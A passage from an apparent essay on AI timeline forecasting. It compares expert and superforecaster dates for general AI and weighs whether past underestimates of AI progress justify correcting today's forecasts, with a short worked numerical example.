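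The same panel gave much later dates for general AI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Forecasters gave these dates on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median forecaster gave this an 80% chance. Without that assumption, an expert who shared the median expert's dates and the 80% estimate would put the chance that general AI has arrived above 50% only from the late 2050s.

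These dates are more than twenty years later than those of the AI Futures Project, whose final milestone requires at least as much ability. Part of the gap comes from the conditions about cost and commercial availability. Most of it probably reflects a real disagreement about how soon success on scored tasks will spread to the rest of professional work.

### Whether past underestimates justify ignoring today's failures

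Past forecasting errors give some reason to expect fixes sooner than intuition suggests. Todd's mathematics forecast failed because he assumed a current weakness would last, and people who assumed the same about weakness at learning from practice in board games were wrong within months.

But forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

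*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August, the speed-up of AI research by AI lagged far behind most of the other measures, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. By November, they judged that it was five months ahead of the scenario. A quantity that goes from well behind schedule to well ahead in three months is either changing very fast or very hard to measure. Either way, its history does not support a fixed correction.

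Most of the big underestimates also concern tasks with a clear score. For open-ended research, the record is tiny. The twelve collaborators who predicted the result of the shadow evaluations gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and neither of the first two papers did. Two papers are too few to show that the collaborators were overoptimistic, but the result is not another example of an underestimate.

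Forecasters may also correct for the same error twice. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A recent trend already includes the faster progress, so someone who starts from it and then moves the date even earlier because past forecasts underestimated progress needs a separate reason to think the trend will speed up. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's updates are so asymmetric. Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago. Tadepalli can be right about some people and Mowshowitz about others.

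In the worked example, a forecaster could account for the track record of pessimism by halving the time to a fix, from one or two years to six months or one year, and keeping the weights the same. This lowers the means from 2.2 and 2.8 years to 1.8 and 2.3. Ignoring the failure would give one year, so even this generous correction removes only about a third of the delay that the failure causes.
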